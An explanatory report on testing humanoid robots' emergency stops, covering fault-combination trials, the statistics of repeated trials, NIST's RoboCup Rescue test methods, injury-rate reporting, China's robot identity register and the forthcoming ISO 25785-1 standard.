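Ten humanoids walk around a closed hall at up to 1.5 metres a second. Padded dummies stand in for the public, and the staff stay behind a barrier. The supervisor knows that a test will happen that day but not when.

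| Fault | How the testers create it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio | They switch off the transmitter while some robots are turning | Every robot comes to rest within 2 seconds and 2 metres, without falling, and stays still when the radio returns |
| Frozen robot | They freeze one robot's main program in mid-step | Its fallback controller brings it to rest, its stop button still works and no other robot hits it |
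| Distracted supervisor | Somebody asks the supervisor a question while a child-sized dummy rolls over the touchline | The nearby robots stop by themselves, at least 1.5 metres from the dummy |
| Conflicting orders | The referee orders a stop while a team's computer keeps sending "run to the ball" | All the robots obey the referee, and none moves until the referee allows a reset |

Afterwards, the testers give the decision logs to someone who did not watch the test. That person has to work out from the logs which fault came first and who sent each command. The logs pass if the answers are right, no records are missing and the robots' clocks agree to within 0.05 seconds.

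The testers first create each fault alone and then combine them. For example, they cut the radio while the supervisor is distracted and one robot is frozen. Four faults that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations. Testing each combination 20 times takes 320 runs, or about 27 hours at five minutes a run.

Good results in one part of the test must not make up for bad results in another. If a single robot keeps moving after a stop command, the whole group fails, even if its logs are good. The engineers then fix the fault and repeat the whole test.

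If ten robots all stop correctly in each of 30 runs, they make 300 successful stops, but this is weaker evidence than 300 separate runs. The robots share a program and a radio channel, so one fault could affect all ten in the same run. For shared faults, the test counts as only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% instead of 1%.

### What kinds of evidence are there?

| Evidence | A real example | What it does well | What it misses |
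|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | Siemens engineers cut a G1's radio link twelve times | Tests real hardware with a known fault | Most conditions outside the test area |
| Simulation | Researchers simulated thousands of emergency stops by a G1 | Allows falls that would wreck a real robot | Anything the simulated world gets wrong, such as a slippery floor |
| Competition | Teams ran almost 500 trials in four days at RoboCup Rescue in 2017 | Compares many robots on the same tasks | Untrained staff and unprotected spectators |
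| Incident report | American investigators traced the Orlando drone accident to wrong settings | Reveals faults that nobody thought of testing | All the shows that went well |

These methods are most useful in sequence. After a G1 robot fell, thrashed and hit a man in the nose, engineers could have looked for the same thrashing in simulation, then reproduced it with a real robot on a padded floor. A competition could then show whether other makers' robots also thrash when they fall.

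### Repeated trials in RoboCup Rescue

The rescue league gives its robots enough time to repeat a task, because one success may be luck. In a 20-minute trial, a robot has ten minutes to cross a lane of gravel, ramps or other obstacles up to ten times, then ten minutes for tasks such as turning valves. The operator works from a separate station without watching the robot directly. If anyone touches the robot, it has to go back to the previous end zone, and the team loses at least two minutes.

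Each team also provides a person to score other teams' trials. This allowed the league to run almost 500 trials in four days in Nagoya, according to NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022). NIST, the American standards institute, develops test methods for emergency robots and relies heavily on competitions to refine them.

Its pass rule asks for 80% reliability with 80% confidence. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* sets out three stages:

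1. The robot passes if it completes 10 repetitions without a failure.
2. If it fails any of them, it does 10 more and passes with at most 1 failure in 20.
3. Otherwise it continues to 30 repetitions and passes with at most 3 failures.

A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has an 11% chance of passing at the first stage. The later stages raise its total chance of passing to just under 20%, which is why the rule gives 80% confidence. The test form in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) still used the rule.

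This threshold is reasonable for climbing stairs, where a failed attempt wastes time. It would be far too low for an emergency stop, because a robot that failed to stop on one press in ten would usually pass. The procedure is more useful. Testers describe the robot's exact configuration, repeat the same task, record every failure and test again after any change to the robot.

NIST lets developers choose expert operators for its trials because it wants to measure the best that a robot can do. A stop test for a public show should instead use the person who will hold the handset at the show, who may be a trainee, as at the museum in Xiangyang.

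None of the 39 ground tests that NIST listed in 2022 measures an emergency stop. The rescue league requires every robot to have one but doesn't say how to test it. Robots can earn eight points for using an arm to press an emergency stop button in the arena, but their own stop buttons aren't scored. Adding a stop test would be easy because the lanes, scorers and radio box are already there. It would also help with humanoids, since *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) lists the same family of tests as applicable to them.

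### Why do incident counts need hours of operation?

One robot model can injure more people than another and still have a lower injury rate. Suppose 10,000 robots of model A and 500 of model B each worked 300 hours near people. If model A injured six people and model B three, then model A injured two people per million hours and model B injured 20.

Three injuries are also too few to give a precise rate. Model B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 58 injuries per million hours. A fair comparison must also account for what the robots were doing, because an hour of high kicks is more dangerous than an hour of waving.

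Humanoid makers say they know of no serious injuries. If they had complete reports covering 300,000 hours of operation near people, with no serious injuries, the upper bound on the serious injury rate would be one per 100,000 hours. But they haven't published the hours or a method for collecting reports, so their statement isn't enough to estimate a rate.

No country seems to have a public scheme that requires operators of humanoids to report both injuries and hours of operation. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from the press. European law requires makers of consumer products to tell the authorities about accidents that cause serious injury, but a humanoid that a company rents to an amusement park may not count as a consumer product. Better data exist for driverless cars. American companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, and California has long collected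 figures on how far the cars drive in tests.

A useful report on a humanoid would include near misses, such as a robot that crosses a boundary line without touching anyone. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they reveal an unsafe robot model sooner. Operators would need some protection from blame, because otherwise those who report near misses honestly would look more dangerous than those who hide them.

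### What could China's register of robots add?

In May 2026, China launched a platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character identity code. The code consists of, in order, two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the serial number. More than 100 companies had issued codes to over 28,000 robots of 200 models, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

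Under the accompanying standard, companies must register every humanoid sold or used in China and recall robots with a common defect. They may not refurbish scrapped robots for resale. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) explains that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. Unitree has connected all its robots to the platform.

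Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind the scheme, told Xinhua that without reliable data recorded at the time of an accident, it is hard to tell whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective.

The register could improve incident data by helping investigators identify the exact model after an accident, even if the robot was wearing a costume. They could also notice that similar accidents in several cities involved the same model or replacement part. Researchers would know how many robots of each model exist, which is a first step towards calculating an accident rate.

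They would still need the robots' operating hours. News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* reports that the platform records maintenance, the settings in which a robot works, and live data on joint wear and battery health. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* says it also records the robot's AI training history. If these reports are right, the platform could probably record operating hours too. Xinhua's two reports mention tracing robots in daily use but don't mention these live readings.

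Neither the code nor the live data would show who ordered a kick, so investigators would still need the decision log. None of these reports mentions a duty to register injuries or a plan to publish accident figures. The standard requires companies to erase stored data before recycling a robot. This protects privacy but could destroy evidence unless someone first checks for an open investigation.

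The register was probably incomplete when it started. It held about 28,000 robots in early June, while China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Its legal force is also unclear. Xinhua describes the rule as "no code, no market access", but Global Times reports that in December 2026 the industry ministry was still proposing a mandatory national standard that would require a tamper-proof identifier for each robot. This suggests the existing rule may not be fully binding.

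### What will the ISO standard for balancing robots cover?

The International Organization for Standardization is writing ISO 25785-1, the first safety standard for industrial robots that fall over without power. It covers two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as wheeled ones that have to balance. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 explained that the experts chose this category because they could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

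Work officially began in May 2025, with more than 120 experts from 17 countries. They aim to publish the standard in about May 2028, which Franklin considers fast. By mid-2026 they had reached a committee draft, an early version that members review before a wider vote.

The existing standards leave a gap. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its copy of the proposal that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry.

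The new standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will not cover robots at public shows. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It would not cover the robot at the Xinjiang amusement park because the park was open to the public, and perhaps also because an operator fully controlled the robot.

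For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A revision of that standard has been through a public enquiry, but the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* (2024) still lists the revision as unpublished. A new international standard for legged service robots tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to iXBT's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). A robot could do well in those tests even if its stop button did not work.

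Until 2028, makers are relying on cages, wheels, controlled falls and their own safety electronics. The chip designer Nvidia has announced a system that interprets sensor data and stops a humanoid when conditions are unsafe. Its robotics director said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often, Mint reported. This could prevent unnecessary stops, but faults can also spread through each connection between the two, so testers should check that the safety brain still works when the functional brain crashes or sends bad data.

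Organisers can't wait for a standard that may not cover them, but they can ask the maker or rental firm how many times somebody has tried to stop this model, in which conditions, with which software version, and how many attempts failed. Under a sensible NIST rule for companies that prefer not to answer, developers may withhold a bad result, but the form shows that they abstained, and a buyer who considers the test critical should treat it as failed.
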